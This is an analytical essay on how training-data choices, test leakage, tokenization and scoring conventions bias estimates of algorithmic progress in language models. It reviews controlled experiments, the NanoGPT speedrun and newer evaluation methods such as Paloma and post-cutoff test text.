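Ho and colleagues also tried three definitions of D, the amount of training text. Their preferred definition counts only distinct text, and the second counts all the text processed, including repeats. Zaremba and colleagues trained their large network for 55 passes over Penn Treebank, so its D is 930,000 tokens under the first definition and 51 million under the second. The third definition gives less weight to repeated passes, so its value falls between these. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit of repetition drops considerably after about four passes.

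Whether D includes repeated text affects what the halving time measures as well as its length. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the number of operations only if D includes repetitions. If D counts only distinct text, the formula understates the compute used for this network 55-fold. The preferred estimate uses distinct text, so strictly it measures savings in parameters multiplied by distinct text, rather than in compute. Early networks usually made many passes over small corpora, so counting repetitions raises their estimated compute and makes later progress look faster.

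For about 90 models in the March version, the number of passes was unknown. Ho and colleagues either left these models out or assumed a single pass.

| Halving time in months (95% interval) | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct text | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| All text processed, unknown models left out | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| All text processed, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
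| Repeats count for less, unknown models left out | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Repeats count for less, one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The March estimates range from 3.5 to 9.2 months. The shorter ones fit the expectation that counting repetitions makes progress look faster, but they also come from a much smaller sample. The longer ones depend on assuming a single pass over the training text, which is implausible for recurrent networks because they typically made dozens of passes.

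In the third row, the estimate fell from 9.1 months to 1.7 between the two versions, and the new interval includes the possibility of no progress. Ho and colleagues called the results under the different definitions "broadly consistent" in March, but in the NeurIPS version they call them "highly noisy" and suggest that assuming one pass may be a poor choice.

None of the three definitions deals with distribution match or leakage, because none takes account of the kind of text.

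### Sorting models by training text

For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues recorded whether each of their models had been trained on the benchmark's training text and on its test text. About 2% had been trained on neither, about 85% on the training text only, and about 13% on both. GPT-2 is presumably in the 2%, since OpenAI removed Wikipedia from its corpus. Models trained on the Pile, which contains all of English Wikipedia, are presumably in the 13%.

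They then refitted the formula to the 85% and got a halving time of 5.7 months, compared with 6.1 for the full sample. This is their only direct check for leakage. If leaked test text had made the later models look much more efficient, removing the models that had learned from it should have lengthened the halving time, but it became slightly shorter. The evidence is weak, because the interval runs from 1.7 to 12.6 months, which includes a halving time twice as long as the estimate. Some leakage also remains, including the test article in WikiText-103's own training portion.

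The check is less useful for distribution match, because the classification records whether a model was trained on the benchmark's training text but not what else it was trained on. The 85% includes recurrent networks trained only on Penn Treebank. It presumably also includes Megatron-LM, whose 174 GB corpus contained Wikipedia without the test articles, and any model trained on web pages before fine-tuning on WikiText.

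The refit partly tests the suspicion that mixing small in-domain corpora with huge web corpora flattens the fitted curve of loss against corpus size. The data exponent rises from 0.030 in the full NeurIPS sample to 0.037 in the 85% used in the refit. This change is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error, and 0.037 is still only a tenth of the 0.37 from controlled experiments. Either the remaining mixture of corpora still flattens the curve, or something else accounts for most of the difference.

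Ho and colleagues' claim that most of their models learned from a larger corpus than the benchmark's own is probably wrong. The number of recurrent networks already makes it doubtful. Even if all 103 transformers had larger corpora, at least 13 of the 127 other models would also need them to make a majority, and some transformers had only WikiText-103. The claim and the 85% figure could both be true if most models had learned from a large corpus that included the benchmark's training text, or had been fine-tuned on that text.

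The error doesn't necessarily undermine their conclusion that the change of training text had a minor effect. If most of the models learned only from the benchmark's own text, the change affects only a minority of them. But that minority includes most of the latest and largest models, which strongly influence a fitted trend.

### Differences in scoring

Ho and colleagues list several scoring differences that their formula does not account for. The largest is the switch from whole words to parts of words, which they cite as lowering perplexity by about 30%. Some of the benefit is real, because a model that processes "walk" and "ed" separately can apply what it has learned about each to "walked". But much of the fall can come from averaging the loss over more tokens. For example, if a model has a perplexity of 60 per word and the new tokenizer splits one word in ten into two parts, its perplexity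 per token is 41, which is 31% lower, even if it gives each whole word the same probability as before. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to appear as a single jump around the time of the first GPT models and to exaggerate progress there.

Undoing a benchmark's odd formatting lowers perplexity by about 10%, which makes comparisons fairer to models trained on ordinary web pages without that formatting. Allowing a model to keep learning during the test sometimes lowers perplexity by a similar amount. Ho and colleagues expect both practices to add mostly noise to the estimate, but note that they would inflate it if they improved scores more in later years.

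The stride, or how far the window moves at each step, also affects the score. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, the tester scores only the second half of each new window, so every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens before it. Ho and colleagues put the effect at around 10%, citing *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In the guide's example, halving the stride from 1,024 to 512 lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 16%, from 19.64 to 16.53. Testers have tended to use larger strides for larger models to save computation, which raises the perplexity of later models and makes progress look slower.

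| Change in scoring | Effect on perplexity | Apparent compute gain on the twentieth-root curve, from a perplexity of about 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of words instead of whole words | about −30% | 13× |
| Undoing the formatting | about −10% | 2× |
| Stride of 512 instead of 1,024, GPT-2 | −16% | 3.3× |

Longer context could matter more than any of these, because context lengths grew year after year. Context is the amount of preceding text that a model can use for a prediction, and more of it usually lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated the yearly effect from two published relations between context and loss, and a record of how context lengths grew. Their estimate is 10% to 60% of the yearly fall in loss that they attribute to better methods. If the measured progress includes this effect, removing it would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

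Whether to remove the benefit of longer context depends on the question. Ho and colleagues treat longer context as a form of progress, since it took new methods to make long windows practical. That is reasonable when a developer has built a model to handle more text, but less so when a tester gives an existing model a longer window. The length of the documents in these benchmarks also limits the benefit. WikiText's 60 test articles average about 4,100 tokens each, so a window longer than that mostly adds text from other articles. The upper end of the estimate is therefore less likely for models with very long windows.

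### Could changes in practice explain 10% a year?

Ho and colleagues' main defence is that changes in evaluation could not plausibly match the 10% yearly fall in perplexity that they credit to better methods. Their own estimate for context length weakens this argument, since at the upper end of that estimate, context length alone accounts for more than half of the yearly gain.

A single large change can also distort the estimates. Replacing CC-100 with the Pile cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, which equals about 3.7 years of progress if perplexity falls 10% a year. The switch to tokens that are parts of words equals another 3.4 years. If both changes had affected every later model and no earlier one, they would account for about seven of the eleven years the dataset covers.

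Suppose the models are spread evenly over eleven years, and only the latest 13% have the Pile's advantage over CC-100. A straight-line fit that ignored model size would then show a spurious fall in perplexity of about 2.4% a year, roughly a quarter of the measured progress. If half of the models were affected, the fall would be about 5% a year. A one-time change can therefore explain a sizable part of an annual trend, but it would have to affect much of the sample to explain most of the trend.

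The refit to the 85% provides a rough check on this calculation. If the 13% that had learned from both training and test text were inflating progress by a quarter, removing them should have lengthened the halving time from 6.1 months to about 8. Instead it fell to 5.7, which is evidence against an effect that large, though the interval is too wide to rule one out.

Ho and colleagues also call the direction of the training-set effect ambiguous, and the history of the corpora supports this. But the effect could still be large. Two large errors might cancel out in this dataset, and a new dataset with fewer recurrent networks could give a different answer.

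Ho and colleagues admit that their model cannot separate better data from better use of data. Choosing a different one of their 90 versions of the formula would not fix this, because none includes a measure of the text itself. Their summary for general readers omits this admission, and the four limitations it lists include neither data quality nor the change of training text.

### Corrections the data would allow

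The simplest untried correction is an indicator for the training corpus. In the simplified formula it would look like this:

ln L = a − s ln C − gY − uI

I is 1 for a model that learned only from the benchmark's own training text and 0 for any other model, and u is the average advantage of such training. The year coefficient g would then no longer include that advantage. Ho and colleagues have fitted a similar indicator for transformers. In the March version, it lowered the predicted loss by 4.6%, which they convert to a 7.2-fold saving in compute.

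Nearly all the models trained on large general corpora were transformers, so this 4.6% may include some effect of the training text. Separating the effects of text and architecture matters because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress in its own accounting to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. A fit with both indicators could separate them only if the data included unusual models, such as transformers trained only on WikiText-103 and recurrent networks trained on web text.

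A single indicator may be too crude, because a model whose corpus excluded Wikipedia, such as GPT-2, should differ from one whose corpus included it. But if the percentages that Ho and colleagues report apply to their 231 models, only about five had learned from neither the training text nor the test text. An estimate for that group would depend heavily on GPT-2 and a few others.

Whitfill proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the fit overstates progress when models trained on smaller corpora are better in some unmeasured way than their size and date suggest. He considered the developer's skill, but a close match between training and test text would have the same effect, and the smallest corpora were the benchmarks' own training sets. If this match is the main source of error, adding the indicator should raise the data exponent and lengthen the estimated halving time. Neither Whitfill's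 note nor either version of Ho's paper includes a fit with the indicator.

Another option is to keep only the models trained solely on the benchmark's training text. The 85% group is too broad for this, and the 127 non-transformers only approximate that set. The NeurIPS version repeats the fit to non-transformers and gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months, which is too wide to be useful. Adding the transformers that had only in-domain training would enlarge the sample and might make the estimate precise enough. The data and code are public, so the main work would be checking each model's training text.

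Such an estimate would be cleaner, but it would describe progress only on small corpora. Methods that suit that setting, such as dropout, may matter less to a developer who has trillions of tokens.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, though they did not prefer that model. Comparing these rates would be a different way to test whether the return of Wikipedia to training text inflated measured progress. If it did, the rate after 2019 should be faster on WikiText than on Penn Treebank, which uses newspaper text. The comparison would be imprecise because few recent models have Penn Treebank scores.

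Scoring differences caused by tokenization are easier to correct. For any model with a public tokenizer, a researcher can count the tokens in the test set and convert the score to a loss per word, as Radford and colleagues did for GPT-2. This would remove the artificial part of the 30% fall and keep the part that comes from better predictions. The vocabulary term is a poor substitute for this conversion because two tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

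The interval could also account for shared corpora if Ho and colleagues resampled whole corpora, each with all the models trained on it, instead of individual models. It would then include some of the uncertainty about which texts developers happened to use. It would probably be wider, since the sample has far fewer corpora than models. It would still not account for any trend shared by all the corpora.

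Whitfill recommends addressing his own problem with experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or with an "instrument". Here, an instrument would be something that changed the training text without changing the methods. OpenAI's removal of Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text in 2019 comes close, because the company did it to avoid overlap with test sets and not because of GPT-2's design. But it was a single decision that affected only a few models.

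## What remains when every model is trained on the same text?

Researchers can also avoid relying on old scores by training an old design and a new one on the same corpus and scoring both on the same held-out part of it. In the simplified formula, the term for match, hq, is then the same for both models and cancels out. Any leaked passages are also the same for both, although a design that memorises more can still gain more from them. Retraining old designs costs money, so these experiments are usually small. An experiment with only one corpus also can't measure how much improvements in corpora have helped.

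### Old and new networks on one web corpus

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports the most direct experiment of this kind. A team at MIT led by Hans Gundlach trained every model on a sample of C4, a cleaned web crawl, with GPT-2's tokenizer, and measured the loss on 500,000 held-out tokens.

The team compared three designs. The oldest was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The "Modern" transformer had the components that were standard by 2023. The "Retro" transformer was the same, except that the team changed four components back to roughly their 2017 versions. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which is less than most of the historical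 models in Ho and colleagues' dataset used.

The team ran ablations, swapping out one component at a time, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants reached. That loss equals a perplexity of 200, so these were very weak models.

| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
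| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The gains measured for separate components overstate the combined gain when multiplied together. Their product, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, is 21.7-fold, but the Modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For the four components that differ between the Modern and Retro transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach's team suggest that an old part works worse in a new design than it did in its own, as a Model T engine would in a modern car, so an ablation exaggerates the value of the new part.

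These small gains also depend on how the team estimated them. Curves fitted to many runs give 7.9 and 1.33, while individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7.

The team then included published estimates for methods they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token), about 3 for better corpora and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined estimate was still only about 76-fold, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold.

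### Gains that grow with compute

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. An ablation on a tiny model would miss most of this gain.

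To look for such methods, Gundlach's team trained each design at many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss it reached at each level of compute C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of C4's irreducible loss. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

| Design | α | A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
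| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes made to transformers after 2017 save about the same share of compute at every size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting the loss of the LSTM equal to that of the Modern transformer and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

compute saving = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28

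where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The team calculated an advantage of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which the LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach.

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations diverge as compute budgets grow, and the older one leads to models that are too large for their training text. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula without running an experiment. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the older advice, but for many models it is unclear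 whether they had.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other methods, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

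The shares are in logarithms because the gains multiply. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain averages 2.1-fold per year, a halving time of about 11 months. A developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP throughout would have gained only about 20-fold from the same methods.

The eight-month figure comes from a formula, fitted by Ho and colleagues, that gives better methods the same percentage effect at every scale. But the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold every year, so an advantage that grows with compute also grows with the date, and the formula's year terms can absorb it. Some of the measured yearly progress may therefore come from running a 2017 invention on bigger computers.

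The rate of progress also depends on which older design researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more and more compute but add no new ideas after the first model. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the annual progress by that comparison is zero.

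Davidson uses another invented example to show that the estimated efficiency gain also depends on the compute level chosen. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that one, the gain is 2.5-fold. Both figures are correct, but the first includes the benefit of the larger budget.

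### What could explain the remaining factor of 6.5

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5. Data bias in the historical estimate may explain part of this factor, since the experiment held the corpus fixed and the historical record didn't. Gundlach's team list better data as one possible cause, along with better tokenizers, many small innovations they didn't test, and error in their own exponents.

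Error in the exponents alone could account for the unexplained factor. The team extended the curves to 2023 models about 65,000 times larger than its largest training run. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain from the tested methods ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. At the low end, a factor of 45 would remain unexplained, and at the high end, the tested methods would account for more than the whole historical gain. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930-fold, which would leave a factor of only 3.2 unexplained.

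The true gap between the exponents may also be smaller than the team measured, because they found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. The 22,000-fold historical figure is at least as uncertain.

Known methods could also account for the gap, even if the training text introduced no bias. The team left the published estimates for tokenizers (1.68-fold) and data (up to 3-fold), which together would contribute up to about 5-fold, out of the total because they considered them too uncertain. The total also excludes gains from longer context, because the team trained every model in the experiment on sequences of only 128 tokens.

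Even the part that comes from data may not be bias, since it could reflect cleaner training text as well as training text closer to the test set. The experiment can't separate these effects because the team never varied the corpus. They note that perplexity is a poor tool for comparing corpora because it depends on the text used to measure it.

A small leftover also would not prove that the bias was small. In-domain training can raise or lower the historical estimate, and an error that lowered it could hide the effect of a missing method.

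The fixed corpus also changes how much some old methods help. Dropout was one of the big advances on Penn Treebank, but when Gundlach's team trained an LSTM on C4, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. These networks had plenty of fresh text, so they needed little protection against memorising it. An experiment on web text therefore can't reproduce the progress that researchers made on small benchmarks, even if it measures everything correctly.

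### A race to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, also holds the source of the text fixed. Contestants try to train a model to a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of 26.6) as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Their shared code, *modded-nanogpt*, downloads its text from FineWeb, the cleaned version of Common Crawl. They started from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train in 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

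By October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026) then reported 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. The total speed-up is about 400-fold, or 68-fold without his entry. Even at 68-fold, the time halved about every five months, which is faster than the eight-month halving time from the historical scores.

The two results are not directly comparable because the contest is measured in seconds and the historical estimate in operations. Many of the records in Brunborg's list came from using the same chips more efficiently. Contestants overlapped calculation with communication between chips, did more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and once gained 2.4% by installing a newer version of the software library PyTorch. None of these changes reduces the number of operations needed to reach the target.

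Other entries changed the test conditions. Contestants gave the model more preceding text during the test, and one entry ruled out impossible continuations of a token during scoring. These are legitimate ways to win a race, but they show that models scored on the same text may still be tested under different conditions.

The problem of shared text is much clearer in Brunborg's own entry. He used idle processors in the chips' host computers to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training data. During training and testing, the model receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and the Book of Revelation that also appear one to five times in the text used to build the table. On such passages, a model without hints has a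 loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the model with hints.

Brunborg writes that most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. Looking up stock phrases also helps predict new text, so his method does more than exploit leakage. The overlap between training and validation text was there for every earlier contestant, but it became far more useful once a method could look passages up. Models trained on the same corpus can therefore benefit from the same leaked text by different amounts. Ho and colleagues left out models that look passages up, so the 39.9-second record is the better one to compare with their estimate.

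The contest also fixes the source of the text more strictly than the amount. Brunborg's table draws on passages that the model most likely never trained on, so his entry uses more text than the model's training run did.

A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, which removes the engineering gains. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked on this track for two weeks. After about 10,000 runs, the best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. With so many attempts at the same target, part of this small gain could come from settings that happen to suit this validation text.

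Both tracks measure progress for one small model and one target loss, so they would underrate methods whose benefit grows with compute and overrate tricks that help only small models.

### Crossing recipes with corpora

An experiment can measure the contribution of data only if it varies the corpus as well as the method. Patel and Han did this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a public corpus and a published recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) for an open model. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and corpus, such as the 2019 recipe on the 2025 corpus, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

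They measured accuracy on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks. They rejected loss on a fixed text because it would have favoured whichever corpus most resembled that text. Loss on a held-out part of each corpus would not have given a fair comparison either, because some corpora are easier to predict than others. Accuracy on OLMES is noisier than loss in models this small, so they repeated runs with different random starting values to reduce the noise.

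At 10^19 FLOP, the change in corpus from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the change in recipe had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a halving time of about 13 months. The change in recipe alone would give a halving time of more than three years.

The low figure for recipes fits the small difference that Gundlach's team found between their two transformers. Both comparisons begin after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which the team credits with most of the gain. Neither result rules out an eight-month halving time for the whole period since 2012, but together they make it unlikely that methods other than data kept improving at that rate in small models after 2019.

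The gains from recipe and corpus were mostly independent. Patel and Han could explain 88% of the variation in scores by adding one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus. This suggests that a recipe's advantage in an experiment using only C4 would be similar on another web corpus. The finding applies only to transformer recipes, though, and given the dropout result, the agreement between corpora could break down for older networks and much smaller corpora.

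The 12.0-fold gain from data does not measure how much data inflated the perplexity record. Some of it may come from training text that resembles the test questions or contains copies of them. Replacing loss with question-answering removed the advantage of training on text like WikiText, but a corpus can also resemble the questions. If UltraFineWeb's developers judged the 2025 corpus's filter by similar benchmarks, the filter will favour text that suits those benchmarks. Experiments by Kim and colleagues showed that such a gain need not carry over to other tests. The questions have also had more time to be copied onto pages that newer crawls collect.

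Other estimates of how much the corpus affects efficiency vary widely. Gundlach's team cite a large 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new corpus.

Patel and Han doubt that their ratio would hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove text that isn't worth learning, whereas a large model can learn from good and poor text together. Developers also train leading models on up to 100 times the text per parameter that would make the best use of the training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they filtered as strictly as the makers of small corpora do, they would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a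 larger corpus of lower average quality. Large laboratories also make wide use of synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

They also think their figure understates the value of better recipes. Many changes in model design since 2019 were meant to make large training runs possible, by keeping training from breaking down or chips from running out of memory. FlashAttention, for example, is a faster way for a transformer to do the calculations that relate each token to earlier ones. It saves time and memory but leaves the number of operations the same, so a comparison at equal FLOP shows no gain from it.

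## Can cleaned or newly written test text make models comparable?

Changing how models are tested takes less compute than retraining them. Researchers have scored models on many kinds of text, on text written after the models' training ended, and on a well-known test after giving every model the same extra training.

### Many kinds of text instead of one

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma from 16 sources, including Penn Treebank, WikiText-103, C4, academic papers, Reddit and computer code. They divided these into 546 domains, such as Wikipedia articles about the visual arts, and aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain in each test set. A model whose training text happens to resemble one domain gains little on the test as a whole.

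Deleting every training document that shared a paragraph with the test set removed only 0.002% of the documents in one web crawl and 2.8% of those in the Pile. The Pile's figure may be higher because it repeats some of its sources. The filter ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, skips computer code and misses reworded copies. It also tends to delete long texts that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Magnusson and colleagues accept this loss in a research experiment but advise caution when training models meant for use.

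Even after cleaning, models that ranked well on Wikipedia articles tended to rank badly on general web pages. Across the six models, perplexity on WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This was its highest correlation with accuracy on any test. Perplexity on C4, which consists of general web pages, had a correlation of −0.77 with HellaSwag accuracy. Both figures can be true only if the WikiText-103 and C4 rankings have a correlation of −0.28 or lower with each other.

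Adding a second Wikipedia test would not have exposed the problem. Paloma includes another set of Wikipedia articles, sorted by subject, whose correlation with HellaSwag is 0.77. By the same arithmetic, its ranking must agree at least weakly with WikiText's. Testing only on Wikipedia can therefore produce consistent rankings that would change on other text.

The benefit of extra training also depends on the domain. As training went from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the loss of the model trained on C4 rose on 65 domains. Loss differences on those domains can't be meaningfully converted into compute savings, because more compute came with higher loss.

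Averaging over all the domains doesn't solve this, because the average depends on the mixture of domains. Paloma's small share of web-crawl pages, for example, counts against models trained only on crawls. A broad test still favors models whose training text resembles its mixture, just as a Wikipedia test favors models trained on similar text, although training text is less likely to match a broad mixture by accident.

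Anyone can score an existing open model on Paloma, but removing test text from its training corpus afterward would not change what the model has already learned. Changing the test would require Magnusson and colleagues to clean the six corpora again and retrain all six models.

### Scoring models that split text differently

For models with different tokenizers, Magnusson and colleagues recommend bits per byte:

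bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If a model gives "castle" and the space before it a probability of 0.05, its loss is 4.32 bits over seven bytes, or 0.62 bits per byte, however many tokens the word takes. Michaelov and colleagues used bits per byte to compare all their models on seven of Paloma's sources, including Penn Treebank and WikiText-103.

The measure puts some tokenizers at a slight disadvantage. A model may spell "castle" with several sequences of tokens, but the test counts the probability of only one. Magnusson and colleagues cite evidence that counting them all would usually change the result by less than 0.5%. On the twentieth-root curve, even a 0.5% change could look like 10% more compute, though only the part that differs between models affects the comparison.

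Converting to bits per byte can't make the scores of early word-based models comparable with those of other models. A network with a 10,000-word vocabulary predicts the "unknown" marker where the original text had a rare surname, and it assigns no probability to the surname itself. Dividing by the bytes of the original text would count the surname as predicted when it wasn't.

### Text written after training ended

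A model can't have memorised text written after its training ended, so to guard against leakage in *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collected 7,000 texts from July 2026, with 500 in each of 14 categories, such as news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, mathematics papers and Python code. They removed near-duplicates and shortened every text to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that all 80 models predicted the same passages.

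The score is a compression rate, and lower is better. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits by giving likely words short codes. The rate is the ideal compressed size as a percentage of the original size, so 6% equals 0.48 bits per byte (6% of eight bits).

Measured progress varies widely by category. This table compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's somewhat larger Qwen3.5 (2026). The last column converts the difference in loss into an equivalent change in compute using the twentieth-root curve, which is only a rough guide for models this large.

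| Text from July 2026 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.23% | 8.60% | 0.4× |
| English encyclopedia | 8.03% | 8.02% | 1.0× |
| English fiction | 10.18% | 10.15% | 1.1× |
| Mathematics papers | 7.47% | 6.06% | 66× |
| Python code | 5.96% | 4.51% | 260× |

Testing only on encyclopedia articles would suggest that nothing had improved in three years, and testing only on news would suggest a decline. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, since both models are older than the test. The most likely explanation is the mixture of training text. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen models did consistently well on science and code, while another family, RWKV, did particularly well on general text. New test text therefore does not remove the effect of distribution match.

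It also introduces a new kind of match, because language and subject matter change over time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this with models of 411 million parameters. They divided three web corpora by year, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model on each year's text. They then tested every model on every year of the same corpus and calculated

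excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t) allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer.

All models for a given corpus had the same design, so better methods can't explain the pattern. On a test from 2026, a model trained on text up to 2025 should beat an identical one trained on text up to 2020. In the simplified formula, match would improve with the date, and progress in methods would look too fast. Old tests should instead make recent models look slightly worse. WikiText's articles, for example, date from 2016 or earlier, so newer web text is further from them in time. The penalty is larger when the training text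 is older than the test than when it is newer, so for the same gap in years, new tests probably distort the comparison more than old ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 compressed BBC news from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. Both models' training text covered that period. On later news, LLaMA did much worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its own training text ended in September 2022. The measured progress from LLaMA to Llama 2 would therefore be almost zero on news from 2019 but large on news from early 2022.

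Larger or retrained models may still show this effect. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on models of nineteenth-century Polish, cites earlier findings that scale alone does not fix the drop in performance on later text, and that further training on newer text only partly reverses it. The report also describes several families of models with successive yearly training cutoffs. Scoring one of these families on WikiText would show how much the date of the training text matters for the historical record.

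Newly written text does not even fully prevent leakage. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may not publish exact training dates and that a text published in July 2026 may contain material that was online earlier. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that models' effective cutoffs often differ from the reported ones. Future models can also train on the July texts, so Tan and colleagues have to keep replacing them.

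Replacing the test text makes new scores incomparable with old ones unless someone retests the old models on the new text. Thomas and colleagues found that web documents have become longer and easier to compress with an ordinary compression program. If a 2028 model gets a lower score on new text than a 2026 model got on older text, part of the improvement could come from easier text. Thomas and colleagues also found signs of a sharp rise in AI-written text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Recent test sets probably contain some of it, which would favour models trained on similar text.

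### The same preparation for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) assumed that developers would always prepare their models for popular tests to some extent, so they instead gave every model the same extra preparation. They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

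Before MMLU, they trained each model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. Before GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. To compare models from before and after November 2023 at equal compute, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is training compute, c is the point at which a model begins to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. The extra training reduced this advantage from 7.3 percentage points to 0.5 on MMLU and from 19.1 to 0.5 on GSM8K. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

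One check of the method gave copies of the older models a deliberate advantage by training them on the same questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received the full preparation, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

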